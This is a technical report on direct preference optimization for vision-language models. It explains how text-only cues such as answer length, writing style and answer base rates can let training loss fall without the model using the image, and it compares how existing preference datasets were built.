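# Text-only cues and off-policy answers as shortcuts in vision-language preference training

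## Preference pairs and direct preference optimization in vision-language models

Preference training is a late stage in developing a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and produces text. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, label one answer in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, and adjust the model to favour the preferred one. They do this largely to stop the model from describing things the image does not show. But if the preferred answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, or come from a different author, the model can learn to favour length or authorship instead, and the training metrics may look just as good as if it had learned to check the image.

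### Vision-language models and hallucination

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical vision-language model as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. A connection module maps those vectors into the space a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it.

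Developers usually train the vision encoder on images and the language model on text before joining them. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes two further steps. Developers align the two parts using captioned images, then fine-tune the joined model on questions about images paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. This joint training uses far less data than the language model's earlier training on text. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images used to train LLaVA, an early open model, with the more than 100 million examples in Flan, a text-only instruction collection.

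A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates these two cases for objects, since some are definitely absent from the picture and others may exist but cannot be confirmed from it. Many hallucinations are good guesses from text. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. A model given only the caption's preceding words ranked "fork" first, while a model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Among the captioning systems tested, those that hallucinated more also made more of these text-driven errors. Li and colleagues similarly found that between 42 and 55 percent of the objects hallucinated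 by four later models were among the ten most common objects in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. Models therefore already tend to answer from text before any preference training begins.

Human annotators for *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found hallucinations in 45.9 percent of answers from GPT-4V, then the most advanced model available. The paper attributes hallucination to instruction tuning, which gives a model good answers to imitate but no bad ones to avoid, making it hard to learn where acceptable description stops. A preference pair supplies both kinds of answer. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. They told crowdworkers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if neither had any, the more helpful one. They used these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the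 vision-language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Most later work on hallucination has replaced the reward model and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO).

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

DPO rests on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of one answer winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For an image $m$, a question $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

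$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid m, x) = \sigma\big(r(m,x,y_w) - r(m,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, its chance is about 88 percent. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from preferences looks for a policy $\pi_\theta$ (the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers) that earns high reward without moving too far from where it started:

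$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(m,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's distribution differs from the reference model's, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

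Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(m,x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(m,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)} + \beta \log Z(m,x).$$

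Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But $Z$ depends only on the image and the question, and the two answers in a pair share both. When we put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and take the difference, $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities for the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m,x)}\right)\right].$$

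Rafailov and colleagues wrote the loss for text alone. The version for vision-language models also conditions each probability on the image $m$.

The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which measures how much the answer's probability has changed since preference training began. It is positive if the policy assigns the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. Despite the name, no separate component scores the answer against the image.

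At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and each chosen answer has a predicted 50 percent probability of being preferred. Each update then raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The update is larger the more the implicit rewards favor the rejected answer, and a pair that the model already separates correctly by a wide margin has little effect. Researchers often track progress by reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward.

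The constant $\beta$ sets how much the two answers' relative probability must change to produce a given reward margin. Yang and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that value, a reward lead of 2 requires the chosen answer's probability to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, relative to the rejected answer's. Small changes per token can multiply to a factor this large because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This also means that the loss treats all tokens alike, so a wrong number in one answer enters it on the same terms as every other word in which the two answers differ.

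### On-policy and off-policy answers

The DPO loss can be computed on answers from any source. In the standard recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model and ask people to choose between them. They note that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that wrote those answers is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers, to reduce the mismatch between the model being trained and the data. Vision-language datasets often depart further from the recipe because their answers were written or corrected by a person or a stronger model.

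Researchers usually describe this difference with the terms on-policy and off-policy, which they use in two senses. In the sampling sense, used in reinforcement learning, an answer is on-policy if the current policy produced it. Strictly, earlier samples become off-policy as soon as the policy is updated. Work on DPO is usually looser and counts an answer as on-policy if it was sampled from the model that training started from.

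Yang and colleagues instead call an answer $y$ on-policy if its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)$, exceeds some small threshold $\epsilon$, regardless of who wrote it. They reason that fine-tuning does not greatly change what a model is likely to write.

An answer can be on-policy in one sense and off-policy in the other. Suppose GPT-4V corrects an answer, and developers fine-tune their own model on the correction until that model assigns it high probability. The corrected answer is then on-policy in the probability sense but still off-policy in the sampling sense, because another model wrote part of it. The same holds for a human-written answer that was already in the model's instruction-tuning data.

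If "on-policy" is defined by a fixed probability threshold, a long answer can count as off-policy even when the model itself wrote it, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their measurements by averaging the log probability per token. In this report, unless otherwise noted, an on-policy answer is one sampled from the model being trained, and an off-policy answer is one that a person or another model wrote, to which the trained model usually assigns low probability.

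### Shortcuts and text-only cues

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance accuracy when the positions changed. It had learned to classify by position, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended feature.

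In an example adapted from *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025), a picture shows four planes and the question asks how many are visible. The preferred answer is "There are four planes visible in the image, flying together across a clear sky." The rejected answer is "There are six planes." A model can lower the DPO loss on this pair by learning either to count the planes or to pick the longer answer.

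Length here is a text-only cue, a property of the answer's text that predicts, without the image, which answer is preferred. One such pair does no harm, but if the preferred answer is longer in most of the dataset, favouring length becomes a shortcut. The same problem arises if the preferred answer is usually shorter. In the original example of Wadhawan and colleagues, the wrong answer is longer because it adds a clause about white trails, and a dataset full of such pairs would reward brevity.

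Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into the behaviour people want, a shallow bias that correlates with the label, and random variation in wording. In the planes pair, the difference between "four" and "six" is the wanted part. The remark about the sky is bias if such remarks regularly accompany preferred answers, and random variation otherwise. The division is conceptual, since nobody can measure the three parts in a given pair, but it shows why the same phrase can be harmless in one dataset and a shortcut in another.

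High reward accuracy doesn't show whether training taught the model to check the picture or to prefer longer answers. This is true even on pairs held back from training, because held-back pairs from the same source carry the same cue. Telling the two apart requires cases where the longer answer is wrong. For example, we could keep both answers about the planes but swap in a picture with six planes, which makes the rejected answer correct. A model that checks the picture should then reverse its preference, while one that relies on length should not. There is already reason to worry that preference training doesn't teach models to use the picture. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed every image from a small model's preference data, and the model scored about as well on a hallucination benchmark as when it trained with the images.

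A preference for longer answers is sometimes legitimate, since annotators may fairly choose the fuller of two truthful answers. But Sun and colleagues observed that longer outputs from vision-language models tend to contain more hallucinations. A model that learns to prefer length may therefore hallucinate more, even though preference training was meant to reduce hallucination.

### How researchers measure hallucination

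CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for captions, is the oldest measure in common use. It compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of those in the image. Its object-level score is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and its response-level score is the share of responses that mention at least one such object. Lower scores are better. If the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" describes an image with no bench, one of its three objects is wrong, so the object-level score is one in three and the whole response counts as hallucinated. Object HalBench applies both levels to detailed descriptions of COCO images, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still reports both scores.

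A model can improve its CHAIR score by writing less. Li and colleagues asked the same models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". With the second wording, the average length of LLaVA's captions rose from 64.3 to 90.7, and its response-level score worsened from 32.7 to 62.7 percent.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 1,004 annotated images, helps to catch this. Its hallucination rate is the share of responses that mention at least one absent object, and its coverage is the share of the annotated objects that a response mentions. Comparing models requires both measures. In the original tests, GPT-4V had a higher hallucination rate than the open model Qwen-VL (30.7 against 23.6 percent), but it also covered more of the objects (67.1 against 49.4 percent).

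MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions about images. GPT-4 rates each answer from zero to six, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers rated below three. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this benchmark because the reference notes for each image are incomplete, so they had people judge the answers instead.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image. Half the questions name an object that is present. The absent objects in the other half are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. This last, "adversarial" set is the hardest to answer by guessing. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses all three sets. Answer length does not affect POPE scores, but a bias towards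 "yes" does. In Li and colleagues' tests, LLaVA answered yes to 95 percent of the questions in the random set and got 54 percent right.

NaturalBench, an adversarial benchmark built from paired questions and paired images, is much harder than POPE under its own scoring method. Wadhawan and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later version of LLaVA, scores 85.9 on POPE and 12.7 on NaturalBench.

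## How the training loss can fall without the image

The image enters the DPO loss only through the probability that the model assigns to each answer. That probability also depends on factors unrelated to the image, such as the answer's length, its wording and how often people give that answer to that question. Simple algebra separates the two influences and shows why a falling loss doesn't show which of them changed.

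### The text part and the image part of the margin

For any answer $y$ to a question $x$ about an image $m$,

$$\log \pi(y \mid m,x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid m,x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term describes how probable the answer is when the model has only the question. The second is how much the image adds, in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. It is negative when the image makes the answer less likely.

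The equation holds for any distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$, but the sizes of its two terms depend on which one we choose. We can run the model without the image, or average $\pi(y \mid m,x)$ over many images that could have come with the same question. *V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the former by passing zeros in place of the visual input. Suppose a model gives the answer "four" a probability of 80 percent for one picture of planes, 20 percent on average over pictures of planes, and 5 percent with a blank input. The image then adds 1.4 nats compared with the average, and 2.8 nats compared with the blank.

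The average over images is easier to interpret than a blank input because it uses only real images, but it takes more computation and is hard to estimate for long answers. A detailed description of one picture is very unlikely given most others, so the estimate depends on whether the sample includes a few similar pictures. A blank input needs only one extra run per answer, but a model trained on few blank inputs may respond to them oddly.

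The DPO reward compares the policy with the reference model, so both terms become changes since the start of training:

$$T(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad V(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta\,(T(y) + V(y))$. Writing $\Delta T = T(y_w) - T(y_l)$ and $\Delta V = V(y_w) - V(y_l)$, the reward margin of a pair and its loss are

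$$M = \beta\,(\Delta T + \Delta V), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(M).$$

The loss depends only on the sum $\Delta T + \Delta V$, so its derivative with respect to either term is $-\beta\,\sigma(-M)$. A one-nat gain from style therefore lowers the loss as much as a one-nat gain from the image.

### How a text-only cue shrinks the gradient

The factor $\sigma(-M)$ is the pair's gradient weight, which scales how strongly the pair changes the model. The table gives the loss and the weight for several combinations, with $\beta = 0.1$.

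| Text part $\Delta T$ (nats) | Image part $\Delta V$ (nats) | Margin $M$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 40 | −10 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The top row shows the model before training. In the second row, a change of style alone has shifted the log-ratio difference by 30 nats. If both answers are 100 tokens long, this means each chosen token has become about 16 percent more probable and each rejected token about 14 percent less probable. The loss has dropped by more than 90 percent, although the model has learned nothing about the picture. In the fourth row, the model has become worse at using the picture to tell the answers apart, yet the pair still counts as a success in reward accuracy.

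Once style has produced a margin of 3, the pair's training signal for learning from the image is about a tenth as strong as it was at the start. An improvement of 10 nats in the image part would have cut the loss by 0.38 at the start, but at this margin it cuts the loss by only 0.03.

This calculation assumes that the cue points to the right answer. When it points to the wrong one, the same change of style gives a margin of −3 and a gradient weight of 0.95, so pairs that contradict the cue gain influence as the others lose it. Suppose a cue points to the preferred answer in a share $q$ of pairs and shifts every margin by the same amount. The loss from the cue alone is then lowest where $\sigma(M) = q$, and the average gradient weight there is $2q(1-q)$. A cue that is right 75 percent of the time gives a margin of 1.1 and an average weight of 0.375, three-quarters of the original, so most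 of the incentive to use the image remains. A cue that is right 95 percent of the time removes most of that incentive, leaving an average weight of 0.095, about a fifth of the original, and half of that comes from the few pairs on which the cue fails.

### Shared cues and memorized pairs

The text part can grow in two ways. When thousands of pairs share a cue such as length, their gradient updates towards it add up, and the learned preference carries over to unseen pairs. The model can also memorize, raising the probability of the particular sentences in each chosen answer and lowering that of the sentences in each rejected one, which requires no pattern across pairs. Memorization shrinks the gradient weight too, even in a dataset without any text-only cue, and it can continue past the limit set by $q$ because it can also fit the pairs that contradict the cue.

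Without images, a model that has only memorized its training pairs should rank held-out pairs from the same source at about chance, while one that has learned a shared cue should do much better. In *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), reward models trained and tested without images ranked held-out pairs almost as well as models that had the images, so those datasets contain cues that generalize. Memorization may still help lower the training loss, especially when training passes over the same pairs several times, as Wang and colleagues did with three passes over their 10,000 pairs.

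### Why models tend to learn easy features first

A model may be able to fit a dataset either from the text alone or by using the image. Several lines of work suggest that neural networks tend to learn the easier solution first, though most of the evidence comes from small classifiers.

The mechanism resembles the shrinking weight above. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization did not change this. Once the network classified the points correctly by their horizontal coordinate, they supplied too little gradient to teach it to use the vertical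 one.

A feature's frequency affects how quickly a network learns it, as does its simplicity. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term "gradient starvation", showed that common features slow the learning of rare ones. In preference data, the two answers can differ in length in almost every pair, while the visual errors vary from a wrong number of planes in one pair to a wrong colour in the next.

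*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) studied DPO directly. For each behaviour $i$ in a mixed dataset, let $b_i$ be the average vector of the preferred examples minus that of the rejected ones. The first DPO update improves behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\bar{b} \cdot b_i$, where $\bar{b}$ combines the vectors of all the behaviours. A behaviour therefore improves faster if its preferred and rejected examples lie far apart and if the vectors of other behaviours point the same way as its own. When the researchers trained pairs of behaviours together, the loss fell faster on the one with higher priority under this analysis. They did not test a text cue against an image cue, but a consistent difference in style has both properties that speed up learning.

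The better a simple feature predicts the label, the more completely it displaces complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple feature, and scrambling it reduced their performance to chance. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks still made some use of the complex features when the simple ones were informative only for some subgroups of the data. Preference datasets are usually closer to this second case, since few text-only cues are right on every pair.

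The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner that picks the solution with the lowest total of $L + N D$. Here $L$ is the cost of describing the solution, $N$ the number of examples, and $D$ the extra cost per example of its imperfect predictions. Applied to preference data, a learner of this kind would switch from a text solution to an image solution at

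$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{image}} - L_{\text{text}}}{D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{image}}}.$$

If the image predicts the labels much better than the text, a modest dataset is enough to make the model switch to the image. If the text predicts them almost as well, $N^*$ is very large, and if it predicts them equally well, no amount of data produces a switch. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on images of coloured digits, where the networks moved from one feature to another along the predicted path. A large pretrained model may not behave the same way, because its earlier training has already made some visual features easy to use.

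### "Unconditional preference" and the question's prior

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used the term "unconditional preference" for cases where a vision-language model learns to prefer one answer over another without conditioning on the image. Their evidence was the no-image experiment, in which a small model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, scored no better on MMHal-Bench when trained with images than without them. Adding more pairs didn't help standard DPO either. The formula for $N^*$ would predict this if the text were nearly sufficient, but noisy labels could produce the same result.

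They then added a second comparison to the loss, which pairs the same answer with the original image and with a cropped copy. Because the answer is the same on both sides, the text part cancels. The model's overall score rose from 2.28 out of six under standard DPO to 2.96, and removing only this comparison from the full method lowered it to 2.36. The biggest gain was on questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Each category score rests on only about a dozen answers, but the overall pattern suggests that standard DPO had failed to teach the model something about the images. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise argues that comparing two answers cannot guarantee that a model interprets the image accurately.

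Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, make the argument for models that answer questions about whole-slide pathology images, which are very large digital scans of tissue. They point out that DPO cancels only what two answers have in common. When a model scores both answers on one slide, the answers are "still separated by the question's prior", meaning how likely each answer is before anyone examines the tissue. They write the reward for an answer $y$ on a slide $s$ as

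$$r_\theta(y \mid s,x) = \bar{r}_\theta(y,c) + \delta_\theta(y,s,c),$$

where $c$ is the context that a slide shares with similar slides: the question, the type of cancer and the site that supplied the tissue. A comparison of two answers on one slide retains $\bar{r}_\theta(y_w,c) - \bar{r}_\theta(y_l,c)$, so a model can lower the loss by learning which answer is usual in that context.

One of their questions is whether necrosis, or dead tissue, is present in a breast tumour. The two possible answers, "Present" and "Absent", hardly differ in length or style. If "Absent" were correct for 70 percent of such slides, a model could still lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.611 by favouring that answer on every slide. Text-only cues therefore include the base rates of answers as well as style. Base rates are also useful knowledge. Zhang and colleagues do not treat them as an error to eliminate,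 noting that pathologists combine them with what they observe.

Their split also differs from the text-image split in that the shared part $\bar{r}_\theta$ includes the staining style typical of a site, which is visible in the slide. A model could identify the site from the stain and answer with the finding that is common there, without using the relevant tissue. Blanking the image would change its answer, so the image part would look normal even though the model had used a shortcut.

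Zhang and colleagues show that training with their alternative to DPO, which compares one answer across two slides, increases the use of image evidence. Their main comparisons do not include an ordinary DPO run with two answers per slide, so their claim about ordinary DPO depends on the algebra.

### Does training take the shortcut?

The algebra shows that a model can lower the loss through text, but whether a particular training run does so has to be measured. In the most direct measurement, both text and image contributed. Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard DPO and compared the log probabilities of accurate and hallucinated answers before and after training. The gap between them moved by 18.54 nats in favour of the accurate answers. Without the image it moved by 7.58 nats, and the part due to the image moved by 11.25. (The two published parts add up to slightly more than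 the total.) The image therefore accounted for about 60 percent of the change, but the text part alone was large enough, at $\beta = 0.1$, to reduce the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.32.

These figures are averages, and they depend on a zeroed image as the baseline. Because the two parts share the model's parameters, an update that makes an answer more likely with its image will often make it more likely without one, so some of the 7.58 nats may be a side effect of learning from the image.

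A model can improve by training without images and still need images at test time. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on geometry problems using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, rather than DPO. They varied whether the model had images in training and, separately, in the test. With images in the test, training on real images raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points and training without them by 13.7. Without test images, neither model gained more than 5 points over the untrained one. So the improvement from training without images still depended on having images in the test. By the same reasoning, Wang and colleagues' no-image result shows that the training images added little to the benchmark score, but not that the finished model ignores pictures.

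Ye and colleagues also built problems that a model cannot solve from the text alone, such as giving the horizontal coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. On new, more crowded plots, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 74.0 percent after 30 training steps with images. Training for the same number of steps with grey rectangles in place of the images produced almost no gain. A model can evidently learn from images when the reward depends on them, which suggests that the training data largely determines whether it takes a shortcut.

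For DPO itself, we can easily adapt a measure from *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026). They gave models an image with a helpful caption and compared the reward margin with and without the caption. Under standard DPO the difference was close to zero, which is ambiguous because a model that reads the image well may have little need of a caption. If we remove the image instead, the difference is exactly $\beta\,\Delta V$, the image part. Measuring this difference on held-out pairs throughout training would show whether the image part stops growing once the text part has become large.

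Showing that the cue caused the slowdown would also require a second training set with the same images and visual errors but no text-only cue. If the image part grew more on that set, the cue had been limiting its growth. Swapping four planes for six would then test whether the model had learned the relevant detail, which a blank image cannot test.

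## What text alone reveals in existing preference datasets

Whether a model can lower its loss through text depends on what the text contains, which depends largely on how the developers made the pairs. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of the preference label. In a ranked dataset, a person or a model compares finished answers and picks the better one. In a constructed dataset, someone repairs a flawed answer to produce the preferred one or damages a good answer to produce the rejected one.

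Constructed pairs are more exposed to text-only cues than ranked pairs. A judge who prefers long answers will still sometimes pick a short one, so length predicts a ranked label imperfectly. In a constructed pair, the label records which answer was altered, so an editor's habit, such as adding an extra clause, goes with the same label every time it appears.

### How developers build the pairs

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, built their dataset, POVID, by adding errors to good answers. They drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the synthetic dialogues used to train LLaVA to follow instructions. They kept the existing answers as the preferred ones and had GPT-4V write the rejected versions. For image descriptions, they suggested that GPT-4V add objects that often appear in such scenes,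 change the number of things or the relations between them, or alter attributes such as colour. They asked it to keep the caption's main meaning but set no limit on length.

One of the paper's examples uses a picture of two men in a small boat with a television on board. The rejected description adds fishing poles, the intended error, and mentions them three times. It also changes the closing words from "their leisurely activity" to "their relaxing day on the water". This change only rewords the ending, but if GPT-4V often writes such endings, a model can use them to identify the rejected answer without the picture.

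Most instruction data of the kind POVID uses was written by language models from text annotations of the images, and Yu and colleagues point out that this introduces hallucinations. "Preferred" in POVID means only that GPT-4V left the answer unchanged, so some preferred answers may also describe things that aren't in the image.

Other developers start from a flawed answer and repair it. For RLHF-V, annotators rewrote only the wrong segments of a model's answers, and Yu and colleagues argued that this keeps both random variation in wording and shallow bias out of the pairs. This must remove most of the variation in wording, since the two answers share nearly all their text. But the words that differ were written by a person in the corrected answer and by a model in the original. The model also tends to repeat the same mistakes. If it often mentions a nonexistent fork when describing pictures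 of food, the word "fork" is evidence of an error even to a reader who can't see the picture.

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 check a model's descriptions against detailed annotations of each image and correct them. The original and corrected descriptions had clearly different distributions of log-likelihood, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to style, not to the hallucinations. They warned that DPO might learn to distinguish a vision-language model's prose from GPT-4's, so they had GPT-4 reword both answers in each pair. The resulting dataset is HA-DPO.

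In ranked datasets, a cue can come from the mix of models that wrote the answers. For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 82,400 instructions with images and drew answers to each from at least four models in a pool of 12. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. To train a model on the ratings, the researchers paired the answers to each instruction, treated the one with the higher average rating as preferred and discarded ties.

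GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models, and its answers received the highest average rating, 4.70 out of five. The next-highest model averaged 3.95 and the lowest 2.35. Some of GPT-4V's lead is surely quality, since it was the strongest model in the pool, and some may be a judge's preference for its own way of writing, but the ratings alone can't show how much each contributed. If the developers drew the models uniformly, only one pair in six would contain an answer from GPT-4V, so recognizing its answers would not be enough to predict which answer was preferred in most pairs. Recognizing all 12 models would help much more, because their average ratings differ so widely.

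The averages don't simply follow capability, either. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 averaged 3.06, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 3.95. The gap may reflect a quirk in the larger model's answers. The faithfulness ratings also closely followed the helpfulness ratings, and VLFeedback's developers suspect that perceived helpfulness influenced the judgement of faithfulness. A fluent answer could then receive a higher rating for accuracy than it deserves.

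Some datasets, such as RLAIF-V and CSR, rank several answers sampled from one model, which removes the difference in authorship. According to Wadhawan and colleagues, such methods rank the samples with a heuristic or a vision-language model but often fail to control for length and style. Any trait besides accuracy that raises an answer's rank can still become a cue. The samples can also be too similar. In SIMA, a dataset that pairs a model's most probable answer with a randomly sampled one, 20 percent of the pairs were duplicates, and a model trained on it with DPO reached a reward accuracy of only about 50 percent.

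### Length and edit distance

Two studies measured surface differences between preferred and rejected answers. Li and colleagues, in *The Devil Is in the Details*, counted how often the preferred answer was longer in POVID, VLFeedback and RLHF-V. Wadhawan and colleagues compared their own dataset, VaPR, whose rejected answers are close edits of the preferred ones, with four others. They measured length in tokens and word-level edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. For example, "There are four planes" and "There are six planes" have an edit distance of one.

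The average length differences in the table below come from combining the published shares and gaps. A negative number means the rejected answer is longer on average.

| Dataset | Method | Preferred answer longer (Li and colleagues) | Preferred answer longer (Wadhawan and colleagues) | Average gap in tokens, ignoring direction | Average length difference, preferred minus rejected | Edit distance in words |
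|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Injected errors | 31.5% | 24% | 16 | −3 | 30 |
| RLHF-V | Human correction | 67.8% | – | – | – | – |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 correction and rewording | – | 41% | 18 | −6 | 49 |
| VLFeedback | Ranking of several models | 59.8% | – | – | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | Ranking of own samples | – | 45% | 15 | 0 | 62 |
| CSR | Ranking of own samples | – | 38% | 27 | −9 | 97 |
| VaPR | Close edits | – | 21% | 3 | +1 | 6 |

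The direction of the length cue depends on how the dataset was built. In POVID the rejected answer is usually longer, as we would expect if GPT-4V tends to add material when it injects an error. RLHF-V and HA-DPO both produce the preferred answer by correcting errors, but it is usually longer in RLHF-V and shorter in HA-DPO, perhaps because some corrections replace a wrong detail with a fuller description and others delete it. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would start at a disadvantage on RLHF-V.

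A large gap in length doesn't always make a useful cue. The two answers in an RLAIF-V pair differ by 15 tokens on average, nearly as much as in POVID. But the chosen answer is longer in some pairs and shorter in others, and these differences almost exactly cancel, so a model can't lower its loss much by favouring long or short answers.

In VaPR, the preferred answer is longer in only 21 percent of pairs, but in the other 79 percent the rejected answer is longer by just one token on average. Many of those pairs probably have answers of equal length, because the two shares add up to 100 percent for every dataset in the comparison, with no separate share for ties. Different treatment of ties may also partly explain why the two studies report different figures for POVID, 31.5 and 24 percent.

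Edit distance needs more care, because Wadhawan and colleagues did not divide it by the length of the answer. Two long answers have more words to change than two short ones. Their appendix separates answers of up to 100 tokens from longer ones, and the order of the datasets then looks rather different:

| Dataset | Edit distance, short answers | Edit distance, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 3 | 19 |
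| POVID | 16 | 53 |
| RLAIF-V | 17 | 76 |
| HA-DPO | 24 | 65 |
| CSR | – | 97 |

POVID and RLAIF-V have nearly equal distances on short answers. RLAIF-V's overall distance is twice POVID's mainly because it contains more long answers, and CSR's is the highest partly because it contains only long answers. POVID's distance of 53 words on long answers is still surprisingly large, since the method is supposed to inject errors into an existing text. Even with several errors per caption, it suggests that GPT-4V reworded much of the text it was meant to leave unchanged.

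Even a length-adjusted edit distance would not measure how well text predicts the label. If two answers differ in every word but the differences are random, a model can't learn anything general from them. A model can identify a rejected answer from a single word if that word appears only in rejected answers. CSR could therefore have a much higher edit distance than POVID even if its labels are harder to predict from text. Measuring how well text predicts the labels requires training a model on the text alone and testing it on new pairs.

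### Reward models trained and tested without images

Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three preference datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with eight billion parameters, and replaced the layer that chooses the next word with one that outputs a single score. They trained each model for one pass over the data with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept the vision encoder frozen.

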